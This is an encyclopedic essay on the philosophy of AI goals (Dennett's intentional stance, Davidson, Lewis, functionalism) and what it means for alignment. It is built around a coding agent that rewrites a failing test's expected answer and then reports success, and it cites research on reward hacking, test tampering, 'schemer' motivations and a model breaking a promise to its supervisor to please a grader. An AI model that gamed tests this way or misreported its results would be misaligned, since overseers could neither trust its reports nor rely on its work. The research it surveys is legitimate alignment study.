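# Whether AI systems have goals or are only interpreted as having them, and what follows for alignment

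## What is at issue when an AI is said to have a goal

The field of AI alignment aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Much of its vocabulary comes from everyday psychology. Researchers speak of an AI that wants something, is trying to do something or has certain values, and many call a system aligned only if it has the right values. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes such statements true. Some think it is a state inside the system, or a state that plays a certain causal role. Others think it is a pattern in the system's behaviour, and still others regard the vocabulary as a useful way of speaking that describes no further fact.

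### The edited test

Suppose a programmer's software fails one test, a short program that runs the code and compares the result with an expected answer. The programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands, to make the test pass. The agent tries two repairs, but neither works. It then changes the expected answer in the test file to the wrong answer the code already gives, runs the test again and reports success.

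The episode is invented, but real agents do this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as "test-oracle tampering" in a catalogue of ways coding agents cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents use this and similar tricks. They altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from that year, passed 76% of one set of altered tasks from large software projects and 2.9% of a set of smaller problems.

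The agent in the illustration can be described in at least three ways. It may want the test to pass. It may want a high score, because its developers trained it by scoring it on passing tests. Or it may want neither and just have a learned habit of rewriting the expected answer when a test keeps failing. All three descriptions account for everything the agent did, and they imply different behavior only when something about the situation changes.

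| What changes next time | It wants the test to pass | It wants a high score | It has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer locks the test file | Looks for another route to a pass, such as code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer | Does the same, if the score depends on this test | Attempts the usual edit, fails, and has no particular next move |
| The agent learns that a separate copy of the test, out of its reach, decides the score | Edits the test in front of it anyway | Leaves that test alone and works on satisfying the copy | Edits the test in front of it anyway |

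The two changes together separate all three descriptions, but neither does so alone. The predictions hold only for an agent competent enough to act on what it wants, and other descriptions fit the original episode just as well. For example, the agent may have wanted to do as it was told and taken "make the test pass" literally. *ImpossibleBench* reports that, on tasks whose tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests, which looks like obedience. But it also cheated at a rate above 85% when the prompt left that request out. When the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests, the rate was 1%.

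Zhong and colleagues also tried something close to the locked file by making the tests read-only. Some models still passed, either by writing code that recognised the test or by redefining equality so that every comparison came out true. A single habit of editing tests does not predict this, but a collection of habits might, so the habit description is harder to refute than it looks.

### Behavioural and motivational alignment

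If the agent had fixed the code instead, the programmer would have had no complaint. But an agent that wanted only a high score would also have fixed the code if it expected someone to check the test file. An AI is behaviourally aligned when it acts acceptably, and motivationally aligned when it has the right goals or values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) draws a similar line between systems that align with human values and systems that share them, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) warns that behavioural compliance may not amount to robust alignment, particularly in the most capable systems. Nobody can test an AI in every situation it will meet, and its goals, if it has any, are relevant to what it will do in the untested ones.

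A widely used definition of alignment is based on an AI's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, regardless of its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the person wanted apples. Christiano admits that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He rejects equating an AI's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to infer that humans are trying to maximise it.

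If an AI system has no goals, it cannot have the right goals. It might still behave impeccably, but calling it "motivationally aligned" would be false or meaningless, and researchers who set out to give it good goals would have to describe their work differently. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) remark in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that much of the discussion of AI safety simply assumes that AI systems will have goals.

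### How a language model becomes an agent

A coding agent is built around a language model, which is a neural network made of simple units whose connections vary in strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right tokens more probable. This stage, called pretraining, produces a network that continues almost any text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers. The most advanced models also learn to write a passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

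Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, regard it as a fallacy to conclude from pretraining that a language model only ever predicts tokens, because this ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped the model for a full description of what it does. Christiano makes much the same point about motives in his remark about evolution.

A language model by itself only returns text. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, uses "harness" for the ordinary, non-learned software around the model, and "agent" for the model operating within that harness. The harness sends the task to the model, carries out any command in the reply, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until a reply contains no command. To train a model for this work, developers give it a snapshot of a real software project, a description of a fault and a hidden set of tests.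 Passing the tests earns reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights so that similar behaviour becomes more likely. This process, called reinforcement learning, strengthens a trick that passes the tests just as it would strengthen a real repair. Researchers call the result reward hacking. Gui thinks coding models that look for a ready-made answer are using a "learned shortcut", which is close to the habit description.

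Reinforcement learning acts on behaviour, so it can leave an AI's motive undetermined. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) imagine a coding agent whose reward combines the tests it passes with a rating from another model. Agents with quite different motivations could earn the maximum reward. One seeks reward, or something close to it. Another, a "schemer", has a long-term aim of its own and collects reward because doing so keeps it in use. A third runs on a "kludge", an assortment of narrower motives and habits that together produce high reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that agents which behave identically in training could behave very differently once people rely on them. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to mean part of a model of the system's inputs and outputs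 that helps to predict its decisions. They do not claim that anything inside the network is structured like a motive.

One experiment on a real model shows how such motives might be distinguished. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completion,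 and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

On this task, the late version looks more like an agent that wants a high score than one with a fixed habit, because a fixed habit would not shift with beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues do not try to settle whether such a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also allow that a different model could learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any such general drive.

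### Beliefs, desires, goals and values

Philosophers class believing and wanting as propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a way the world might be. An agent may believe that a test passes, want it to pass, or suppose that it passes in order to work out what would follow, and the agent will act differently in each case. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, the network might be representing either killing humans or avoiding killing them. He adds that even someone who had found the whole proposition would still need to know whether the system takes it to be true or aims to make it true.

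Belief, roughly, is taking the world to be a certain way, and desire is being moved to make it a certain way. More exact definitions differ on whether an agent must represent what it desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows a long tradition in defining a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or as a ranking of such states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For an agent to want a test to pass, List's definition requires something in the agent that represents the passing test, while Stalnaker's requires only a disposition to act in those ways.

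A goal is the state of affairs that a desire aims at, and AI researchers often use the word where "desire" would sound too human. Chalmers sees an advantage in this, since people who doubt that AI systems have minds can still grant them goals. Even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* defines a value as a standard for what counts as good or bad. An agent can finish with a goal, such as making a test pass, but a value such as honesty continues to rule out some ways of reaching later goals. This distinction is a problem for definitions of desire in terms of action alone, such as Stalnaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that judging something good also disposes a person to pursue it, so these definitions fail to distinguish that judgment from desire.

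A standing attitude also differs from one that is active now. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief isn't active. In a neural network, Chalmers suggests, standing attitudes would lie in the weights, which stay fixed after training, and active ones in the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular text. Saying that a model wants high scores attributes a standing goal to it, while saying that an agent is now trying to get a test to pass attributes an active one. The programmer's request might be enough to produce that active goal, even if the model's weights hold no lasting goal related to tests.

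### Whether, which and how anyone could know

People arguing about AI goals often confuse three questions: whether a system has goals, which goals it has, and how anyone could find out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) addresses the first question and argues that language models as such have no autonomous goals. The o3 experiment was about the second. Someone could be sure that the agent in the illustration wants something without knowing whether it wants the pass or the score. Someone else could think there is a definite answer but doubt that present methods can find it. Millière and Buckner, who treat the detection of attitudes as a separate debate, describe one reason for such doubt. Researchers trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, but the classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

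How we find out whether a system has goals is easy to confuse with what having goals consists in. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett counts anything that the strategy predicts well as an intentional system by definition, so a good enough record of prediction settles whether the system has goals. For List, the strategy's success is only evidence of goals, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not what the ability consists in. A system could therefore be predicted very well this way and still have no goals.

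Whether an AI has goals is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Millière and Buckner point out that systems built on language models could have some limited agency without being conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise treats beliefs and desires as fairly undemanding to attribute to a language model, and advises more caution about conscious experience. But *AI Wellbeing* notes that, on some theories, desires consist partly of dispositions to feel. On those theories, an agent that felt nothing might not really want the test to pass.

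### The main positions

According to interpretivism, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make good sense of by attributing them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this view to language models and specifies that this behaviour includes what the system would do in other circumstances. Functionalism identifies a mental state with whatever plays a certain causal role linking inputs, other states and behaviour. Representationalism requires an internal state that carries the content of the belief or desire (for example, that the test passes) and drives what the system does.

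The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily more basic than the behaviour they produce, and "goal reductionism" for the view that talk of goals only categorises patterns of behaviour. Fictionalists hold that goal attributions are a useful pretence and not literally true. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the neutral term "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire when an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire, whether or not it really has one.

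## Interpretivism: goals as patterns that interpretation picks out

Interpretivists can say that a system has goals while knowing very little about how it works internally. Dennett's version of the view, the best known, grew out of an account of how people predict what things will do.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing against a chess computer who wants to know its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means examining the machine's circuits and using the laws of physics to work out what it will print. This would work in principle, but the machine has too many parts for anyone to keep track of. People mostly take the physical stance when something has broken, for instance to predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

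A player who takes the design stance ignores the machine's materials and predicts the same move by following the program's instructions, assuming the machine works as its designers intended. A player who takes the intentional stance doesn't need to know the circuits or the program. The player works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board, and expects the computer to make it.

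Each shortcut saves work but adds a way for the prediction to fail. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program plays badly. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had to ask what a good player would do. This seldom singles out one move, but it rules out most moves, since a typical position offers many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen sensible ones, as Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*.

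*True Believers* sets out the intentional strategy in four steps. An observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett supplies rules for the second and third steps. The observer assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The observer also assumes that people have basic desires, such as for survival, food and comfort, and that they want whatever they believe to be the best means to these ends. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie, and so do strange or harmful desires.

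The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires. When a prediction fails, the observer first revises their view of what the agent knew or wanted, and only later doubts its rationality. If the failures continue, the observer may give up on the intentional stance and look for regularities in how the system responds, which is a kind of design stance.

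Dennett's claims for the strategy became bolder. In 1971 he said that his definition of an intentional system did not imply that such a system really has beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour. He didn't mind if people called them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. To believe a particular thing, on this view, is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief, and the same goes for wanting.

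### Why a useful pattern can be real

This can sound like instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for prediction and describes nothing. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain why it isn't. He had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and the comparison was criticised both by people who thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions and by people who thought they were obviously real, whereas he wanted a position in between.

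Dennett starts with a printed picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it to someone dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can describe the bars in a phrase and list the stray dots, which takes far fewer bits. If there are too many stray dots, listing them takes so many bits that describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He bases this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than itself.

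The same test works for goals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, each between two options, and in 950 of them it takes the option that better serves one goal, such as getting tests to pass. Listing the choices costs 1,000 bits. A shorter description names the goal and then says where the agent departed from it. Pointing to one choice in a thousand takes about ten bits, so fifty exceptions would cost 500 bits, but a more efficient code does better. If a fraction *p* of the choices serves the goal, the best code needs on average

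H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per choice. For *p* = 0.95 this is 0.286, or about 286 bits for all 1,000 choices. The whole description therefore costs 286 bits plus whatever it takes to state the goal, and it beats the list if stating the goal takes fewer than 714 bits.

| Choices that serve the goal, out of 1,000 | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for stating the goal |
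|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 600 | 971 | 29 |
| 800 | 722 | 278 |
| 950 | 286 | 714 |

At the usual eight bits per letter, 714 bits can hold a sentence of 89 letters, while 29 bits is too little for a four-letter word. The limit also keeps an observer from gaining anything by inventing a goal with so many clauses that every choice serves it, because the clauses take about as many bits as the exceptions they replace. The calculation assumes that the recipient of the description already knows which options the agent faced and can work out which of them serves the goal.

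Dennett returns to the chess computer with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps by a fixed rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. In principle, such a grid can contain a general-purpose computer running a chess program, spread over trillions of cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. If they realised that the cells were playing chess, they could predict the next move by thinking about chess instead, though they might sometimes be wrong.

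However, a description can easily be shorter than the list. A lectern that stays put for 1,000 minutes can be described very briefly, and "it wants to stay where it is" would do. A description shorter than the list shows that the behaviour has some pattern. Before anyone concludes that the pattern is a goal, the description that mentions a goal should also be better than plainer ones, such as "it doesn't move" for the lectern or, for the coding agent that rewrote its test, "it edits the expected answer when a test keeps failing".

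### Two goals in the same behaviour

More than one goal can pass the test on the same data. Suppose a second goal, as short to state as the first, also fits 950 of the 1,000 choices, but none of its fifty exceptions are the same. The two descriptions are then equally long. Both correctly predict 900 choices. On the other 100 they give opposite predictions, and each is right 50 times. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who use rival patterns to bet on what comes next. Both get rich, which they couldn't do if either pattern were an illusion.

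A goal's simplicity can also make up for a worse fit. A goal that fits only 920 choices needs about 402 bits to record the exceptions, 116 more than the first goal, so the two descriptions are equally long if the simpler goal takes 116 fewer bits to state. Jones defends a crude pattern on similar grounds. Brown's pattern is more accurate, but each prediction takes Brown so much work that Jones can place more bets.

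Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but they sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Brown was right, but Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Both could have equally good records over the long run, and their failures might contain nothing that would help either improve. A close look at the moments before Ella acted would have favoured Brown, but Dennett replies that anyone who looks that closely has switched to the design or physical stance. He concludes that no deeper fact makes one account the description of her real beliefs.

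An observer who knows the two goals that each fit 950 choices can say that the agent does whatever both recommend, and then list what it did in the 100 cases where they conflict, at one bit each. This description takes 100 bits plus the statement of both goals, so it is shorter than a description using either goal alone if each goal takes fewer than 186 bits to state. In that case, the tie was a sign that the agent had two goals. The definition in *True Believers*, which appeals to the best interpretation, would presumably favour this third description, since the observer can use it to work out which predictions to trust. All three descriptions count as real under the test in *Real Patterns*.

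### Davidson, Lewis and Stalnaker

The philosopher Donald Davidson approached interpretation through language. In what he called radical interpretation, an interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and can tell only which sentences the speaker holds true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter can't work out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't work out what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to hold belief fixed while studying meaning, by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the interpreter can then take the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson thought charity was part of what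 interpreting someone is, so it isn't optional for an interpreter.

Charity still leaves some choices open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there can never be a single correct way of determining what a person means and believes. Davidson found this harmless because he thought rival interpretations were like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for measuring the same thing. Dennett considers this a bad analogy. Jones and Brown make different predictions about what Ella will do, whereas Fahrenheit and Celsius readings never conflict.

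Belief and desire are similarly circular. Dennett notes that a man standing under a tree gives evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. Stalnaker therefore defined each in terms of the other. On his definition of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. So behaviour is evidence only for a combination of beliefs and desires. The coding agent that rewrote the expected answer may have wanted to pass by any means and known that the old answer was right, or it may have wanted correct software and believed that the old answer was a mistake.

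Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more evidence. The paper began as a response to Davidson, as Stalnaker recounts in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis supposes that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the particles and fields that make him up, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual connections among these facts. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter only as a device for asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

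Lewis requires an interpretation of Karl to fit Karl's internal workings as well as his behaviour. An interpreter who knew both could distinguish a person from an imagined machine that looks up a stored reply to every input, even if the two behaved identically. AI researchers are closer to having this knowledge than psychologists have ever been with people, because they can read every weight and activation in a network, although they often don't know what those numbers mean.

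In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Applying the revised version to a language model would require deciding what its kind is, which might be all the copies running on the same weights or all the models a company trains in the same way.

### Models that coin names

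In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald use interpretivism to draw a conclusion about language models from how the models handle new names. They challenge the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet only because a person once wrote the name to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that Gopnik's idea can accommodate even sentences that nobody has written before, since the model gets both its words and its ability to combine them intelligibly from human text.

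New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before. In a second task, a model has to draw a new picture with keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe the picture using those names, so the things named are new as well.

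Someone who thinks of language models as libraries could look elsewhere for a human intention, such as that of the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald answer that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt. They see more promise in the idea that readers give the name its meaning. But anyone who says this must explain why a sentence that the wind blows into the sand means nothing, even though people can read it.

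An interpretivist can say that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, because this accounts for what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. For Lederman and Mahowald, beliefs and desires explain behaviour well when the explanation is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and predicts accurately enough in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. An apple's fall does not meet this standard, because a desire to reach the ground is about as simple an explanation as gravity but gives worse predictions. When a person buys a cup of coffee, explaining the purchase in terms of cells would be enormously more complex than saying the person wants coffee, without being accurate enough to make up for it.

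Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretivism some chance of being true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They assume that models can do both tasks and leave it to others to measure how reliably. An intention to keep using a name is also modest compared with the goals that alignment researchers worry about.

### Agents that take their goals from a prompt

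Coding agents give an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret. An agent divides a large task into smaller ones, writes and debugs code across several files, runs tests and tries again when a plan fails. It often writes out its plan before following it. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretivist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan. They don't think lacking a body rules this out, because a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires.

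They also see reasons for doubt. The user's prompt sets the agent's objective, so the desire an interpreter attributes to it may merely repeat the instructions. Each session starts without memory of earlier ones, so the agent never builds up lasting beliefs. Its behaviour depends on pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and these may not produce a coherent set of desires.

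The doubt about prompts is weak on Dennett's account. The chess computer got its aim from programmers, and he says the intentional stance works on it regardless of its origin. An employee who takes on a goal from a manager still has that goal. But the doubt does affect which goal to attribute. If an agent does whatever it is prompted to do, the shortest description of its behaviour over many sessions is that it wants to follow instructions and pursues each task as a means to that. This description doesn't fit GPT-5 well in the *ImpossibleBench* experiment, where it kept cheating even when it wasn't asked to pass every test.

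The lack of memory is a more serious difficulty, because citing a goal can do little to shorten a record that is already short. Listing twenty two-way choices takes only twenty bits, and hardly any goal can be stated in so few. A coding agent chooses among far more than two possible commands at each step, so one long session may still provide a long enough record. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent in one session might want to win at chess and have no interest in the poem that the same model wrote the day before. Alternatively, a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the model's behaviour in every session. They offer both ideas as replies to the problem that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, but they leave the question open. They regard this problem as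 potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

### Thermostats and robot vacuums

Critics object that interpretivism implies that almost everything has beliefs and desires. Dennett himself applies the intentional strategy to clams, describes apple trees as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground. But he excludes a lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. People already know that it will stay put, and they choose its beliefs and desires to match.

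Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, though about the most minimal one there could be. He first grants it a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, then decides that even these attribute too much to it. The same device with different connections could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it is specific to heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and harder to interpret its states as being about anything else. He finds no "magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world, only differences of degree that eventually become very large.

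In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that words like "want" and "know" describe the psychology of living things, so applying them to a machine can be inaccurate even when they explain its behaviour. For example, DeVita thinks it is inaccurate to explain a robot vacuum's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the apartment. Likewise, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might be processing data about positions without pondering its moves.

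An interpretivist can reply that this assumes the point in dispute. If wanting something is just behaving in ways that the attribution predicts well, then "want" never referred to a particular kind of machinery, and unfamiliar machinery doesn't make the attribution false. DeVita's own alternative also relies on goals. It describes AI systems with "cognitive graphs", diagrams that lead from a query through stored information to an output, and the graph for a desire-like state ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal. DeVita is more persuasive in warning that people who hear that a language model wants something may imagine a human psychology that the interpretivist never meant to attribute. Chalmers's "quasi-desire" is one attempt to prevent this confusion, though DeVita finds explanations in those terms hollow.

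The thermostat also shows why it matters which other descriptions a goal-based description has to improve on. An engineer can describe a thermostat's mechanism in a sentence, so describing it as having a goal is no simpler. Nobody has a comparably short account of how a coding agent works. But if a thermostat stops having goals once someone understands its wiring, the same might happen to a coding agent if someone came to understand its weights.

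### Whether goals depend on who is looking

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem by imagining Martians who can predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If people have beliefs and desires only because others need the stance to predict them, then from the Martians' point of view people have none.

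Dennett admits that his presentation had sometimes encouraged this reading, but he rejects it. An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But if they don't see that countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

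Dennett also imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to make predictions. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating everything that will happen on the road, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. A Martian who knew nothing of the intentional stance would think the Earthling's success was magic.

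The Martians therefore don't prove that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation, but the observer still has some influence. Dennett says that when two patterns do equally well, the observer chooses between them on practical grounds. The length of a description also depends on its language. A goal that takes two words in English might take pages in a language without terms for tests or scores. Mathematicians have proved that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. With a budget of 714 bits, though, that amount could determine whether a goal counts as a pattern. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism and proposes a stricter criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern.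 If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting.

### The assumption of rationality

The intentional strategy assumes that a system is rational, though real systems often aren't. Dennett thinks the strategy can't work without this assumption. Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting on the left and cheese on the right. An observer who credits the mouse with beliefs about both still can't predict what it will do without assuming that it will draw the obvious conclusion and go right. Rationality here means doing what best serves some goal, given the available information, whether or not the goal is sensible. If a creature breaks a rule of reasoning in certain cases, the observer can make exceptions for those cases, but each exception makes prediction more cumbersome.

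A determined observer could protect the assumption by inventing beliefs. Dennett's example is someone who insists that a woman didn't think her gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and that she had this fantasy for some further reason. He thinks such a string of excuses refutes an interpretation. Counting the bits in the description gives the same result, since every excuse makes it longer. Dennett also accepts that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

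The assumption carries a particular risk when the system is an AI. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its purpose. He can defend this for people and animals, because evolution has shaped them to want roughly what they need. For a coding agent, the most obvious purpose is the one its developers had in mind. An interpreter who started there would assume the motivational alignment that researchers want to check. Training offers no guarantee like the one Dennett finds in evolution, because it can also produce reward hacking. The interpreter can revise the attribution when it fails, but an agent that behaves well whenever anyone is checking would give the interpreter no reason to do so.

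Dennett thought intentional explanation was incomplete, since it presupposes rationality and so cannot explain it. He compared it to a loan. A theorist who describes one part of a brain as sending a message to another has borrowed intelligence, because something has to understand the message. The theorist must eventually repay the loan by finding mechanisms that do the job without understanding anything. The success of the intentional strategy doesn't reveal what those mechanisms are like. They might include sentence-like states that match a person's beliefs one by one, and in *True Believers* Dennett expected some version of this hypothesis to prove correct. But he insisted that it was a separate empirical claim, and that someone could doubt it and still accept that there are real patterns of belief and desire in what people do.

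## Functionalism and representationalism: goals as states inside the system

Dennett left scientists to discover what mechanisms produce a pattern of wanting. Functionalists and representationalists think that anyone who says what an agent wants is already making a claim about those mechanisms. For a functionalist, the coding agent wanted the test to pass if some state inside it did the job that wanting does. A representationalist adds that this state must have been about the test passing.

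### The job that a goal does

Functionalism developed partly in response to the problems of logical behaviourism, the view that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how they are disposed to behave. A behaviourist might translate "Blanca wants some coffee" as "Blanca will order coffee if someone offers it". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it will rain may still leave their umbrella at home because they enjoy singing in the rain. Functionalists therefore refer to other mental states when they define one. Blanca wants coffee if she is in a state that tends to make her order it when someone offers, unless she has a stronger desire to avoid it.

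Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. If pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing, anxiety and a desire to be rid of it, then a Martian with silicon in place of nerves could be in pain. This approach doesn't rule out in advance that a neural network could have mental states, including goals.

The causal role of a goal has roughly four parts. Something triggers the goal, such as a request or a lack of food. The goal then combines with the agent's beliefs to select actions, so the agent acts differently if its beliefs about how to achieve the goal change. The goal persists through obstacles, producing new attempts when earlier ones fail. And it stops producing attempts once the agent believes it has succeeded, even if that belief is false, as when a person who wrongly thinks the door is locked stops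 trying to lock it. Some philosophers would add other parts, and *AI Wellbeing* mentions the suggestion that a desire also influences what an agent pays attention to.

### Lewis's detective story

This definition of a goal mentions beliefs, and a definition of belief would have to mention goals. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define both at once without circularity. He imagines a detective explaining the murder of Mr Body to a gathered household. The detective says that X, Y and Z did it together, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, that Y set a time bomb in the attic on Tuesday night, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names and the detective never defines them, but by the end everyone understands them. X is whoever did what X does in the story. If the story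 is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a story of the same kind. It consists of everything that everyone knows about how perceptions, mental states and actions cause one another. Let T[*d*, *b*] be such a theory, where *d* and *b* are its words for a desire and a belief. Replacing those words with variables gives what philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey:

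∃*x* ∃*y* T[*x*, *y*]

This means that some pair of states stands in the causal relations that the theory describes. It contains no psychological words. Lewis then defines the desire and the belief together, as the only pair that fits:

(*d*, *b*) = the unique (*x*, *y*) such that T[*x*, *y*]

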